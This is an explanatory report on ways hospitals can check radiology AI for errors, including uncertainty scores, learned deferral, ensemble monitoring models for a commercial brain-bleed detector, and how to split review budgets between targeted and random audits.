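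A plain AI score can also work much better than it did in Utrecht. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used an AI that scored 122,969 Norwegian examinations from 1 to 10. If the AI had cleared scores of 1 to 5 and radiologists had read the rest, screening would have found cancer in 0.60% of examinations instead of 0.61%, with half the reading. The Dutch researchers had a stricter target, because they required detection at least as high as with double reading, and their AI performed worse than a single radiologist. A hospital would probably gain more from a better model than from a better way to measure the same model's uncertainty.

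Since November 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark has used a plain AI score in routine screening to decide whether one or two readers review each mammogram. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that about 70% of mammograms went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 33.5%.

### Learned deferral

An uncertainty rule doesn't account for how accurate the radiologist is. Sending the radiologist a difficult case doesn't help if the radiologist is more likely than the AI to get it wrong. In learned deferral, the developer trains a rule on past cases that each include the AI's output, a radiologist's reading and the reference standard. The rule then sends each new case to the AI or the radiologist, whichever is more likely to be right. The invented figures below show how this rule can differ from an uncertainty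 rule.

| AI score | AI wrong | Radiologist wrong | Uncertainty rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1% | 2% | AI | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 25% | 30% | Radiologist | AI |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 45% | 20% | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 0.9 to 1 | 15% | 5% | AI | Radiologist |

In the bottom row the AI is overconfident, and the learned rule corrects for it because the training cases showed how often such high scores were wrong. In the row for 0.2 to 0.4 the AI is unsure, but the radiologists do slightly worse than it does.

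The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in 2023. It leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns from the AI's past scores when to accept its answer and when to defer to a clinician. CoDoC does not need the images, so a hospital could in principle add a similar rule to a commercial product if the product shows its score.

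Recent evidence from real radiologists is less encouraging. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of labels, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Ordinary learned deferral, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

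This large gain may have little to do with spotting difficult cases. A version of the rule that used only the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, and not the X-ray or the AI's score, also reached 97.5%. Giving the same model the image features lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. The rule seems to have learned which kind of reader is best for each finding. That could help a department allocate its work, but a quality team could not use it to choose which of 500 fracture X-rays to reopen.

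Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' readings into one average reader because different people had read different images, whereas a real department has to defer to whoever is on duty. They repeated the experiment on two larger collections and again found that the third choice helped, but for these they simulated the answers of both the AI and the radiologists using it.

Learned deferral also needs expensive data. The hospital must know the correct answer for many past cases, including ones where the AI and the radiologist agreed, or the rule will learn the mistakes they share. It must retrain the rule whenever the AI changes, because a score of 0.9 from the new version may not mean what it did before.

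### Confident errors

A list sorted by uncertainty puts confident errors, meaning wrong answers with scores that indicate little doubt, at the bottom, where no reviewer will reach them. The Dutch rule would have missed only one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One of the two original radiologists had also seen nothing wrong, and the woman was recalled only after a further reading settled their disagreement. The AI's uncertainty was 0.57, low enough to count as certain. If that figure is entropy in bits, it corresponds to a cancer probability of about 13% for the suspicious region, which is considerable doubt for a case classed as certain. A stricter threshold would have sent her mammogram to radiologists but left the AI with fewer examinations to decide.

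Confident errors are much more common in a recent study of brain bleeds. Tombach and colleagues tested a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head CTs. It missed 20 bleeds and gave each scan a confidence score from 50% to 100%, based partly on how close the result was to the decision threshold and partly on an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty. The researchers tried a range of cut-offs and preferred 60%. If radiologists also reviewed every negative scan below that level, they would have 73 more scans to read, and the number of missed bleeds would fall to 16. (The paper describes this as a reduction of three, which does not match its count of 20.)

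Four bleeds in 73 scans is a good yield, about one in every 18, compared with one in 128 when choosing at random from the scans that the AI marked clear. But the capture rate, the share of all missed bleeds that review would find, is only 20%. The other 16 missed bleeds were in scans where the AI's confidence was high. These figures may overstate how well the score works, because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same scans they used to judge it, and a second radiologist looked only at scans where the AI and the report disagreed.

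More sophisticated measures of uncertainty may not find those 16. An AI becomes uncertain when an image contains evidence for both answers, such as a bright spot that could be blood or calcium. If nothing in the network responds to a 3 mm bleed, the scan gets the same low score as a healthy one, and repeating the prediction 20 times gives 20 low scores. Small bleeds are also the ones these products miss most often, so a list of uncertain cases is likely to be least effective at catching the most common misses.

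The software can also give false alarms high scores. For example, old surgical material can look so much like fresh blood that the software scores it near 1. But a radiologist usually corrects these errors while reporting the scan.

### Unfamiliar images and hidden scores

A network produces a score for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that score is not necessarily near 0.5. A product trained on adults may give a child's head CT a confident score, such as 0.01. Tombach and colleagues used only one scanner model and advise other hospitals to re-evaluate the confidence threshold for themselves.

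Shafie and colleagues measured part of this loss on Canadian mammograms. At the strictest target, which kept 98% of cancers for a radiologist, software trained on Canadian mammograms could dismiss 19.7% of cases. Software trained on American and Australian mammograms could dismiss only 13.0% of the same cases, about a third fewer. At a target of 95%, the share fell less, from 21.7% to 19.9%. The score was still informative at a new site.

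If the software answers in words, a hospital can also get a score by asking it how confident it is. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested this on eight small, freely downloadable models that can read both images and text. The models judged whether single slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On slices from brain tumour patients, no confidence threshold for any model selected answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. At an error rate of 10%, the best model could keep 24.4% of its answers and the others at most 2.5%.

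This is because the stated confidence depended mostly on which answer the model gave. One model, Gemma-4-12B, averaged 97% confidence when it reported an abnormality ("yes") and about 90% when it reported none ("no"), whether or not it was right. High confidence therefore went with correct answers in the tumour patients, where "yes" was correct more often than "no", but with wrong answers in healthy volunteers, where every "yes" was wrong.

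Testing on healthy people could therefore lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 4% of the abnormal slices, but because it almost always answered "no", it met a 20% error target on the healthy volunteers without deferring any slices. These were general-purpose models looking at isolated slices, so the results are weak evidence about approved radiology products. They are a good reason to distrust the confidence percentages a chatbot gives for its own readings until someone has tested those percentages on both sick and healthy local patients.

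Often the hospital has no score to test. The confidence score in the brain bleed study exists only in the prototype. The related product that Siemens sells returns a single image marked "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". The version of RAPID ICH in the Danish study also returned no score. When the software doesn't show a score, reviewers can't tell which unflagged scans it nearly flagged, so a missed bleed that scored 0.49 is as hard to find as one that scored 0.01.

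The supplier's software must calculate a number like this internally, so a buyer can ask in the contract for the raw score for every examination, including the unflagged ones, stored with the software version and the threshold in use. A label such as "high" or "low" confidence is less useful, because the hospital can't choose its own cut-off to match the number of examinations it can review. If the supplier refuses, the hospital needs a warning sign from outside the product, such as a separate monitoring model that examines the same images.

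## Use other models to check a closed commercial product

A hospital that can see only a product's answer, not its score or inner workings, can still run other models on the same images and check whether they agree with the product. This needs no help from the supplier. It also needs no radiologist's report, so it would work on scans that the AI reports autonomously.

### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

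A radiology group at Stanford University described the best-documented example, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. The primary model was an FDA-cleared product that gives a yes or no for each head CT and points out suspicious slices. Its maker has not disclosed its design or training data. EMM works as follows:

1. The primary model reads the scan and answers "bleed" or "no bleed".
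2. Five other networks, which differ in design and which the group trained separately for the same task, read the same scan.
3. Each network works through the scan in overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its probabilities and gives its own yes or no.
4. Software counts how many of the five gave the same answer as the primary model. None is 0% agreement, three is 60% and five is 100%.
5. Thresholds turn the count into a message telling the radiologist to have increased, similar or decreased confidence in the primary model's answer.

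| Networks that agree | Primary model found a bleed | Primary model found no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

The group chose these thresholds with advice from radiologists, after measuring the primary model's accuracy at each level of agreement. They intended "decreased" to mark scans on which the model was significantly less accurate than usual.

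It takes more disagreement to cast doubt on a negative result than on a positive one, because disagreement with negative results is common and often wrong. In the group's test, at least one network disagreed with the product on 1,112 of the 2,076 scans it had left unflagged, and 697 of those had no bleed. Where bleeds are rarer, an even larger share of these disagreements would be wrong. Flagged scans are fewer, and a radiologist has to look closely at them anyway, so doubting one adds little work.

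### Results on 2,919 head CTs

The group tested EMM on 2,919 scans from its own institution, 45% of which showed a bleed.

| | Primary model right | Primary model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

If reviewers opened every scan on which the models did not all agree, they would review 1,302 scans (45%), which would include 454 of the 592 errors (77%). Errors would be present in 35% of the reviewed scans, compared with 20% of scans picked at random. Of the 1,617 scans they skipped, 138 (8.5%) would have errors.

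This is a useful but modest improvement on chance. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* stresses that EMM failed to detect a wrong answer in only 4% of cases, but that is 4% of all scans, most of which the product had read correctly. EMM missed 23% of the product's errors.

The product also did unusually badly in this test. The published counts imply that it found 783 of 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of 60%, and that 532 of its 592 errors were missed bleeds. A hospital with a better product, or fewer bleeds, should not expect one in three reviews to find an error.

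### What happens when bleeds are rarer

At the group's institution, 16.7% of head CTs showed a bleed, including 34.8% for inpatients, 9.1% for outpatients and 6.5% for emergency patients. The group therefore resampled its test scans to imitate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. It assumed that radiologists would reread every scan marked "decreased confidence" and always get it right. The table shows how much accuracy would rise, relative to the product alone, and what share of scans radiologists would reread needlessly.

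| Prevalence | Flagged scans: gain in accuracy | Flagged scans: needless reviews | Unflagged scans: gain in accuracy | Unflagged scans: needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gain for flagged scans grows as bleeds become rarer, because more of the flags are false. At 5% prevalence the product's PPV would be about 46%, and a relative gain of 38% would raise it to about 63%. The gain for unflagged scans shrinks, because there are fewer missed bleeds to find while the number of needless reviews barely changes. The group concluded that warnings about unflagged scans bring a net benefit only at 30% prevalence. At 15%, the percentages of corrections and needless reviews are nearly equal, and at 5% needless reviews outnumber corrections by more than three to one.

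But that comparison gives a needless review of a normal scan the same weight as a missed bleed. Working back from the study's figures, we estimate that at 5% prevalence the product would leave about 9,350 of 10,000 scans unflagged, and about 200 of those would contain a bleed. A hospital could use several methods to choose which unflagged scans to review.

| Unflagged scans reviewed | Reviews | Missed bleeds among them | Yield |
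|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 170 | 4 | 2% |
| All five networks object | 170 | 38 | 22% |
| At least one network objects | 4,290 | 158 | 4% |

The strict rule finds ten times as many missed bleeds per scan reviewed as random selection would, even though the group saw a net loss. A radiologist interrupted during a shift may resent four needless warnings for each useful one, but a quality team looking for errors would welcome that ratio. The rule's greater weakness is that it would leave about 160 of the 200 missed bleeds unfound. The looser rule would find most of them, but reviewers would have to open nearly half of the unflagged scans.

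Stanford Medicine's summary matches the 30% prevalence to emergency departments and the lower levels to inpatients and outpatients. But by the group's own counts, prevalence is high among inpatients and lowest among emergency patients. A hospital that relied on the summary could turn on the warnings for unflagged scans in the wrong department.

### How much data and how many networks

The five networks were trained on a public collection of 18,370 head CTs that RSNA assembled for a 2019 competition. Monitoring generally improved with more training scans, but the benefit began to level off after about 10,000. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief by members of the same group (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), puts that point at about a quarter of the collection, or 4,600 scans. Adding networks also helped, up to a total of four or five.

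At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on only 918 scans did best. The group thinks the large networks trained on the whole collection, in which 41% of scans show a bleed, had adapted too closely to that mix. A hospital that wants to monitor emergency scans should therefore compare several versions of the monitoring model at its own prevalence before choosing the largest.

To adapt EMM to another disease, a hospital would need labelled scans of that disease to train the networks. Language models can now extract labels from old reports, with the errors described earlier. The RSNA collection is licensed only for academic and non-commercial use, so a company that wanted to sell such a monitor would need other scans.

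### Why models make the same mistakes

Of the 138 errors that all five networks agreed with, 117 were missed bleeds and 21 were false alarms. Most involved either extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. Radiologists had labelled a subset of 281 scans in detail, and among those with bleeds, bleed volume was the strongest predictor of full agreement. The monitor is therefore most reliable on large bleeds, which the product and the radiologist are also least likely to miss.

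The 117 bleeds missed by the product and all five networks are far more than independent errors would produce. If each network independently missed 30% of the 532 bleeds that the product missed, all five would miss the same bleed about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), which is about one bleed in the 532. To produce 117 shared misses by chance, each network would have to miss about 74% of the 532.

The networks can fail on the same scans, because a very small bleed is hard for any of them to detect and because, like the ensembles described earlier, they share any gaps in their common training scans. The commercial product may have the same gaps, since it may also have been trained on the RSNA collection, though the group could not find out whether it was. When the group monitored an open-source model instead, it trained that model on half of the collection and EMM on the other half. The two models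 therefore learned from different scans, but those scans came from the same hospitals and the same labelling effort.

Commercial products trained elsewhere make similar errors. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, 10 of the 11 bleeds the product missed had a low grade on a severity scale for head injuries, and calcium deposits caused 16 of its 46 false alarms. Two of the 11 patients died in hospital, but one died of a stroke and the other of a complication of COVID-19. The misses that models share may therefore be less dangerous on average than other misses, though a small bleed can grow, particularly in a patient taking blood thinners.

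False alarms seem to differ more from product to product. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, described earlier, also recorded what each product had wrongly marked as blood. One product made 85 of its 110 false marks on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on a nearby vein. Another made only 7 of its 98 there. Checking either product's results against the other's would therefore have revealed many of its false alarms.

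A monitor's accuracy matters as much as its independence for finding missed bleeds. Aidoc's product missed 17 of the 176 known bleeds, and the weakest product missed 68. Aidoc's product would have revealed at least 51 of the weakest product's misses, even if both products missed the same 17 bleeds, whereas the weakest product could have revealed at most 17 of Aidoc's.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a general study of paired models, makes the related point that two models can have less correlated errors and still share more of them. Suppose a product misses 100 of 1,000 bleeds. A good monitor also misses 100, including 50 that the product missed, which is five times as many as expected by chance. A poor monitor misses 600, but its errors are unrelated to the product's, so the two share 60. The poor monitor is more independent but catches only 40 of the product's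 errors, while the good one catches 50. A hospital should therefore judge a monitor by the share of the product's errors it catches, not by how different its design is.

If the monitor is clearly better than the product, the hospital should have a reason for not using the monitor's answers instead. One possible reason is that a research model the hospital trained itself has no regulatory approval for diagnosis. Without such a reason, it makes sense to switch to a second product that is much better.

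### Measuring how unusual a scan looks

Members of the Stanford group have since built a monitor using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* previewed their presentation at RSNA's 2025 meeting. The group took an existing model that links images with text and retrained it on the hospital's own CT scans and reports. The monitor doesn't classify scans as showing a bleed or not.

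The model turns each scan into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. The group then compares a new scan with earlier ones that had no bleed and that the product had correctly left unflagged. If **e** is the new scan's embedding and **e**₁ to **e**ₙ are those of the earlier scans, the warning score is their average cosine distance:

score = average of [1 − (**e** · **e**ᵢ) / (|**e**| |**e**ᵢ|)]

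Each term is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If the product doesn't flag a scan that lies far from the correctly cleared ones, it may have missed something.

The product under test missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. The monitor raised sensitivity to 75% or 81%, depending on the threshold, by catching about 60 or 100 of the missed bleeds. Carey's preview describes the rise in false alarms only as moderate, so the yield of the reviews is unknown.

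The method doesn't need structured labels for training or a report for the scan it is checking, so in principle one model could monitor several products. It still depends on human judgement, because the retraining used radiologists' reports and the group needed known results to select the correctly cleared scans and set the thresholds.

Other research gives reason to doubt that embeddings capture what matters medically. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a radiologist looked at 300 sets of three chest X-rays and chose which of two was clinically more similar to the third. The embeddings of 18 public models matched the radiologist's choice 43% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. A second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of 100 sets. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) warns that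 an embedding can lose small abnormalities and still do well on diseases that change the whole image. If head CT embeddings behave the same way, this kind of monitor will also miss the smallest bleeds. The Stanford group's retraining may help, but the preview of their ten-minute talk doesn't provide enough evidence to tell.

The closest published test of the idea concerns segmentation, in which the AI outlines an organ. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, scored each outline on MRI scans of the prostate and the hippocampus (part of the brain) by its distance from correct examples. They used the Mahalanobis distance:

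s = (**e** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**e** − **μ**)

Here **μ** is the average of the correct examples and **Σ** describes how they vary, so a deviation counts more in directions where correct examples vary little.

An embedding of the whole image worked poorly because it reflected how a hospital's scans look, not whether the outline was right. Focusing on the outlined region cut the ranking error within prostate sites from 7.3 to 3.0, on a scale where 0 is perfect. This remedy suits false alarms, where the product has marked a region the monitor can inspect, but not missed bleeds, which have no marked region.

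### Asking a general vision-language model

Evidence from 2026 gives little support for using a general vision-language model, which takes an image and answers questions in words, instead of training a monitor. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (Tushar and Rubin, 2026) tested whether five public models could tell if a single CT slice contained a lung nodule. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 65%, where guessing gives 50%. One model answered "present" for almost every slice. On computer-generated slices that contained a nodule, the other four all missed the same nodule 50.5% of the time, compared with 38.4% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote of the five on real scans reached 60%, below the best model alone.

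In the same study, drawing a box around the nodule raised the balanced accuracy of one model, MedGemma, from 61% to 96%. But slices without a nodule had no box, so a model could score well by answering "yes" whenever a box was present, and Tushar and Rubin do not count this as detection. A checker given images with the product's own marks could agree with them in the same way, so the hospital should send it the unmarked images.

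The checker's answer may not depend on the abnormality. Evidence includes *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) and *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026). The second paper is less conclusive than its title suggests, because medical specialists also reported a finding in 16 of 36 images edited with one tool and 17 of 36 edited with another. Some of the models may have been responding to traces left by the editing. A hospital can run a simpler test by giving the checker the wrong patient's scan and seeing whether its answers change.

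*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes Rad-Linter, a language model that compares a report's wording with the scores of an image classifier. The model did poorly before specialised training, but afterwards it beat a rule-based checker by 18 to 33 percentage points on most kinds of error, though only slightly on findings the report had left out. The test's answer key came from automatic labels and score thresholds, so the results show that Rad-Linter learned those conventions, not that it finds real diagnostic errors.

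Training a model on a hospital's own scans may be more promising. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* compared NeuroVFM, a model trained on one health system's brain scans, with OpenAI's general model GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. Both drafted reports on 1,155 examinations during one week in January 2026, without influencing care. Reports from the NeuroVFM system led to more accurate decisions about critical findings and urgency than GPT-5's reports did. The study tested how well the models read scans, and none of these studies used a general model to check a deployed commercial product.

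### Who checks the monitor?

A monitoring model is itself an AI product whose errors somebody has to measure. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider making suppliers enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. They suggest that an independent body may need to oversee the monitoring because suppliers are reluctant to reveal how their products work, and they propose the American College of Radiology, which is developing an accreditation scheme for AI. An outside body would have less reason than a supplier to choose a flattering test. But it could not establish how well a monitor works at each hospital, and Fang and colleagues report that EMM's performance differed by patients' gender, age and race.

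Testing a monitor on pooled scans from several hospitals can make it look good even if it can't pick out the errors within any one of them. Suppose a product is wrong on 40 of 100 scans at one hospital and 2 of 100 at another, and the monitor only detects which scanner was used, ranking all of the first hospital's scans as more suspicious. Reviewing those 100 scans catches 40 of the 42 errors, but within either hospital the monitor does no better than choosing scans at random. Joham and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their own data, where some methods scored better on the pooled cases than within each site. A buyer should ask for separate results from each site, and preferably for each scanner.

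Checking a monitor locally takes up radiologist time that the monitor was supposed to save. A hospital would need about 66 missed bleeds to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that EMM catches. If 5% of scans show a bleed and the product is as poor as the one in the Stanford test, radiologists would have to reread about 3,000 unflagged scans to find that many, which would take about 440 hours at the pace of the US veterans' service. A better product misses fewer bleeds, so the search would take longer.

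The hospital can get a rough answer sooner by running the monitor on scans where radiologists reported a bleed that the product missed, and counting how often the monitor flags the miss. The result will probably be too favourable, because the sample leaves out bleeds that the radiologists also missed. But if the monitor fails on the bleeds that radiologists found, it is not worth testing further.

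Synthetic scans are another inexpensive way to screen candidate monitors, because whoever generates the scans knows where the abnormalities are. Tushar and Rubin found that the model that scored best at detecting nodules on synthetic slices also scored best on real ones. But when the task was to name the lobe containing the nodule, the best model on synthetic slices was never the best on real ones. A hospital can therefore use synthetic scans to help decide which candidates to test properly, but not to estimate how many errors the chosen monitor will miss.

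Somebody also has to repeat the test when the product or the monitor changes. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that shows clinicians a model's output only if the model has a label stating its intended use, known failure modes, performance in different patient groups and date of last revalidation. The same rule would suit monitors. In Great Britain, a monitor that tells radiologists how far to trust an AI result would plausibly count as software that assists clinical evaluation. The hospital would then have a legal duty to test the monitor as well as the product.

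## Divide a limited number of reviews between likely errors and a random sample

A hospital can use disagreements, uncertainty scores or monitoring models to rank its scans by how likely the AI is to have made an error. It must then decide how far down the list to review and how many reviews to reserve for randomly chosen scans.

The hospital in the earlier example has an AI that gets 100 of 10,000 scans wrong and radiologists who have time to review 500. This section assumes for now that a reviewer never overlooks an error. A random 500 scans would contain about five errors, while a ranking that works well might place 50 errors among its top 400 scans. The hospital could review those 400 and use its last 100 reviews for a random audit of the other 9,600 scans, which contain the remaining 50 errors.

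### The capture curve

The yield (the share of reviewed cases that contain an AI error) is 50 of 400, or 12.5%. The capture rate (the share of all AI errors that fall among the reviewed cases) is 50 of 100, or 50%. The hospital knows its yield as soon as it finishes reviewing, but it can only estimate the capture rate, because that also depends on errors nobody has found.

Both figures change as reviewers work down the list. The table follows an invented ranking that fits the example.

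| Scans reviewed, from the top | Errors captured | Yield so far | Yield of the latest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 33 | 16.5% | 13% |
| 400 | 50 | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| 500 | 54 | 10.8% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.25% |

A capture curve plots errors caught against scans reviewed. Random selection gives a straight line, because reviewing 5% of the scans catches about 5% of the errors. A perfect ranking would catch all 100 errors in the first 100 reviews. Real rankings fall between the two, with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

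The last column is the most useful for deciding when to stop working down the list. After 400 reviews, reviewing the next 100 scans on the list would find four more errors. Using those 100 reviews for a random audit of the other 9,600 scans would find about half an error on average. The audit would therefore find three or four fewer errors, so it needs some other benefit to justify it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) gives one point on a real curve. The AI misclassified 34 of 1,000 test images, and a rule based on its confidence and entropy selected 18 for review. Twelve of the 18 were errors, so the yield was 67%, and the capture rate was 35% (12 of 34). A random 18 would have contained 0.6 errors on average, and a perfect selection would have contained 18. Alshamlan could not draw the rest of the curve because nobody had kept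 the individual images' scores, which is another reason for a hospital to store them all.

Researchers often summarise a ranking by its AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct result. AUC covers the whole ranking, but a hospital reviews only the top of it. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested uncertainty measures on AI that outlines blood vessels in the retina, skin lesions and bowel polyps. In four of nine comparisons, one measure had the higher AUC but the other captured a larger share of the errors when 20% was reviewed. The best measure could also change with the unit of review, such as a pixel, a region or a whole image. A hospital should therefore compare how many errors each ranking captures within the number of reviews it can do, using the unit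 its radiologists review, which is usually a whole examination.

### Put a missed bleed ahead of a misjudged cyst

So far every error has counted the same. If the AI looks for several findings, a ranking by likelihood of error can fill up with harmless mistakes, since these are often the most common. A simple correction is to rank cases by

priority = chance of an AI error × harm if nobody corrects it × chance that a review would prevent the harm

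Suppose a panel of doctors decides that a missed bleed is 20 times as harmful as a misjudged brain cyst, and that a review would be equally likely to prevent either harm. A scan with a 5% chance of a missed bleed then scores 1 (0.05 × 20), and a scan with a 40% chance of a misjudged cyst scores 0.4 (0.4 × 1). The radiologist reviews the scan with the possible bleed first, even though the AI is probably right about it.

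The effect on a review plan can be large. Say that 30 of the 100 errors are missed bleeds and 70 are misjudged cysts.

| | Missed bleeds in the top 400 | Misjudged cysts in the top 400 | Errors captured | Harm captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by chance of error | 10 | 40 | 50 | 36% |
| Ranked by priority | 25 | 10 | 35 | 76% |

The harm-weighted ranking finds fewer errors but more than twice as many bleeds. A quality team that switched to it and reported only how many errors it found would appear to have got worse.

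Real error counts can be just as misleading. For *RadMatch* (2026), a study of methods for grading radiology reports, four radiologists marked errors in reports to which the researchers had added false statements. They found 1,582 errors and judged 29% of them clinically significant. Abdominal reports had more errors than chest reports (841 against 741) but fewer significant ones (198 against 262), so a department that used the raw count to assign reviews would have prioritized the wrong group of reports.

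The last term in the formula is easy to forget. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which is not about medicine, compared ranking answers by risk alone with a ranking that also considered whether a review could repair the answer. When 5% of answers could be reviewed, the two rankings reduced exposure to wrong answers equally well. But the score for error remaining after the repairs was 0.989 with the risk-only ranking and 0.903 with the ranking that considered repair. In radiology, reviewing a missed bleed may be instructive, but correcting the record won't help a patient who has already had surgery for it.

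The weights are judgements, and a different panel might choose others. In the example, though, the possible bleed stays ahead of the possible cyst as long as the panel considers a missed bleed at least eight times as harmful as a missed cyst. The panel should settle the weights before anyone sees the results, so that it can't choose the ones that make the product look good.

### Why targeted reviews can't measure the overall error rate

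This example again ranks scans by chance of error, to keep the arithmetic simple. The hospital has reviewed its top 400 scans and found 50 errors, a rate of 12.5%, but the AI's true error rate across all 10,000 scans is 1%. The hospital can't work out the true rate from these reviews alone, because they contain no information about the other 9,600 scans. The reviews are consistent with any total from 50 to 9,650 errors.

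*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about testing any model on the cases where it is least certain, because those cases tend to be harder than average. The yield is also a poor guide to trends. If it fell from 12.5% to 8% next year, the AI might have improved, or the ranking might have become worse at finding its errors.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 people have a screening scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to the whole group gives about 67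 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, which lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

The scaled figure is uncertain because it is based on only five cancers. The sensitivity would have been 69% if the 40 biopsies had found three cancers and 49% if they had found seven. The scaling is also valid only if the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan, which is doubtful if their doctors had a reason to order the biopsy. A hospital can avoid this second problem by choosing its sample at random.

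Published research on AI often has the same gap. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven of them linked the records of women who screened negative to a cancer registry, where missed cancers would eventually appear.

The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that hospitals without language software can use targeted manual review to get "equivalent assurance on a smaller scale". Targeted review can provide that assurance for the PPV, but not for the overall error rate or sensitivity, however carefully the reviewers work.

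### Why 100 random cases are too few

The random audit is meant to show how many errors the ranking missed. In the example, the remaining 9,600 scans contain 50 errors, about one in 192. A random sample of 100 of these scans will contain no errors about six times in ten.

Finding no errors in a random sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. If a share *p* of scans contain an error, the chance that *n* random scans contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so a hospital that finds no errors in *n* random scans can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

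| Random cases reviewed, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain among 9,600 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 288 |
| 300 | 1% | 96 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

If an audit of 100 cases found no errors, the hospital still could not rule out 288 further errors, nearly six times as many as actually remain. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 reviews, six times the hospital's review budget.

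The table also assumes that every reviewed case is free of errors, which becomes less likely as a hospital reviews more. A random sample of 300 of these scans would be free of errors only about one time in five, and a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 16 errors. One error in 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for judging the safety of treatments, adds that a count of zero means little until someone has asked how thorough the search was. The same caution applies here, because a reviewer can overlook errors.

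### The weighted estimate

To estimate the total, the hospital adds the errors it found in the fully reviewed group to a projection for everything else:

estimated errors = errors in the fully reviewed group + size of the rest × (errors in the sample / size of the sample)

Suppose the hospital reviews 600 random scans instead of 100 and finds three errors. Each sampled scan represents 16 scans, so each error counts as 16. The estimate is 50 + 9,600 × 3/600 = 50 + 48 = 98, close to the true figure of 100.

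That closeness is partly luck. The estimate would have been 82 with two errors in the sample and 114 with four. The 95% confidence interval for three errors in 600 runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, so the total could plausibly be from 60 to 190. With only 100 random reviews, the estimate could not come near 100, because it would be 50 if the sample had no errors and 146 if it had one.

The table uses the capture curve above to compare ways a hospital could divide 500 reviews between likely errors and a random sample. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimated total, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true total.

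| Targeted reviews | Random reviews | Errors found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 54 | No estimate possible |
| 400 | 100 | 50 to 51 | 69 |
| 200 | 300 | 35 | 46 |
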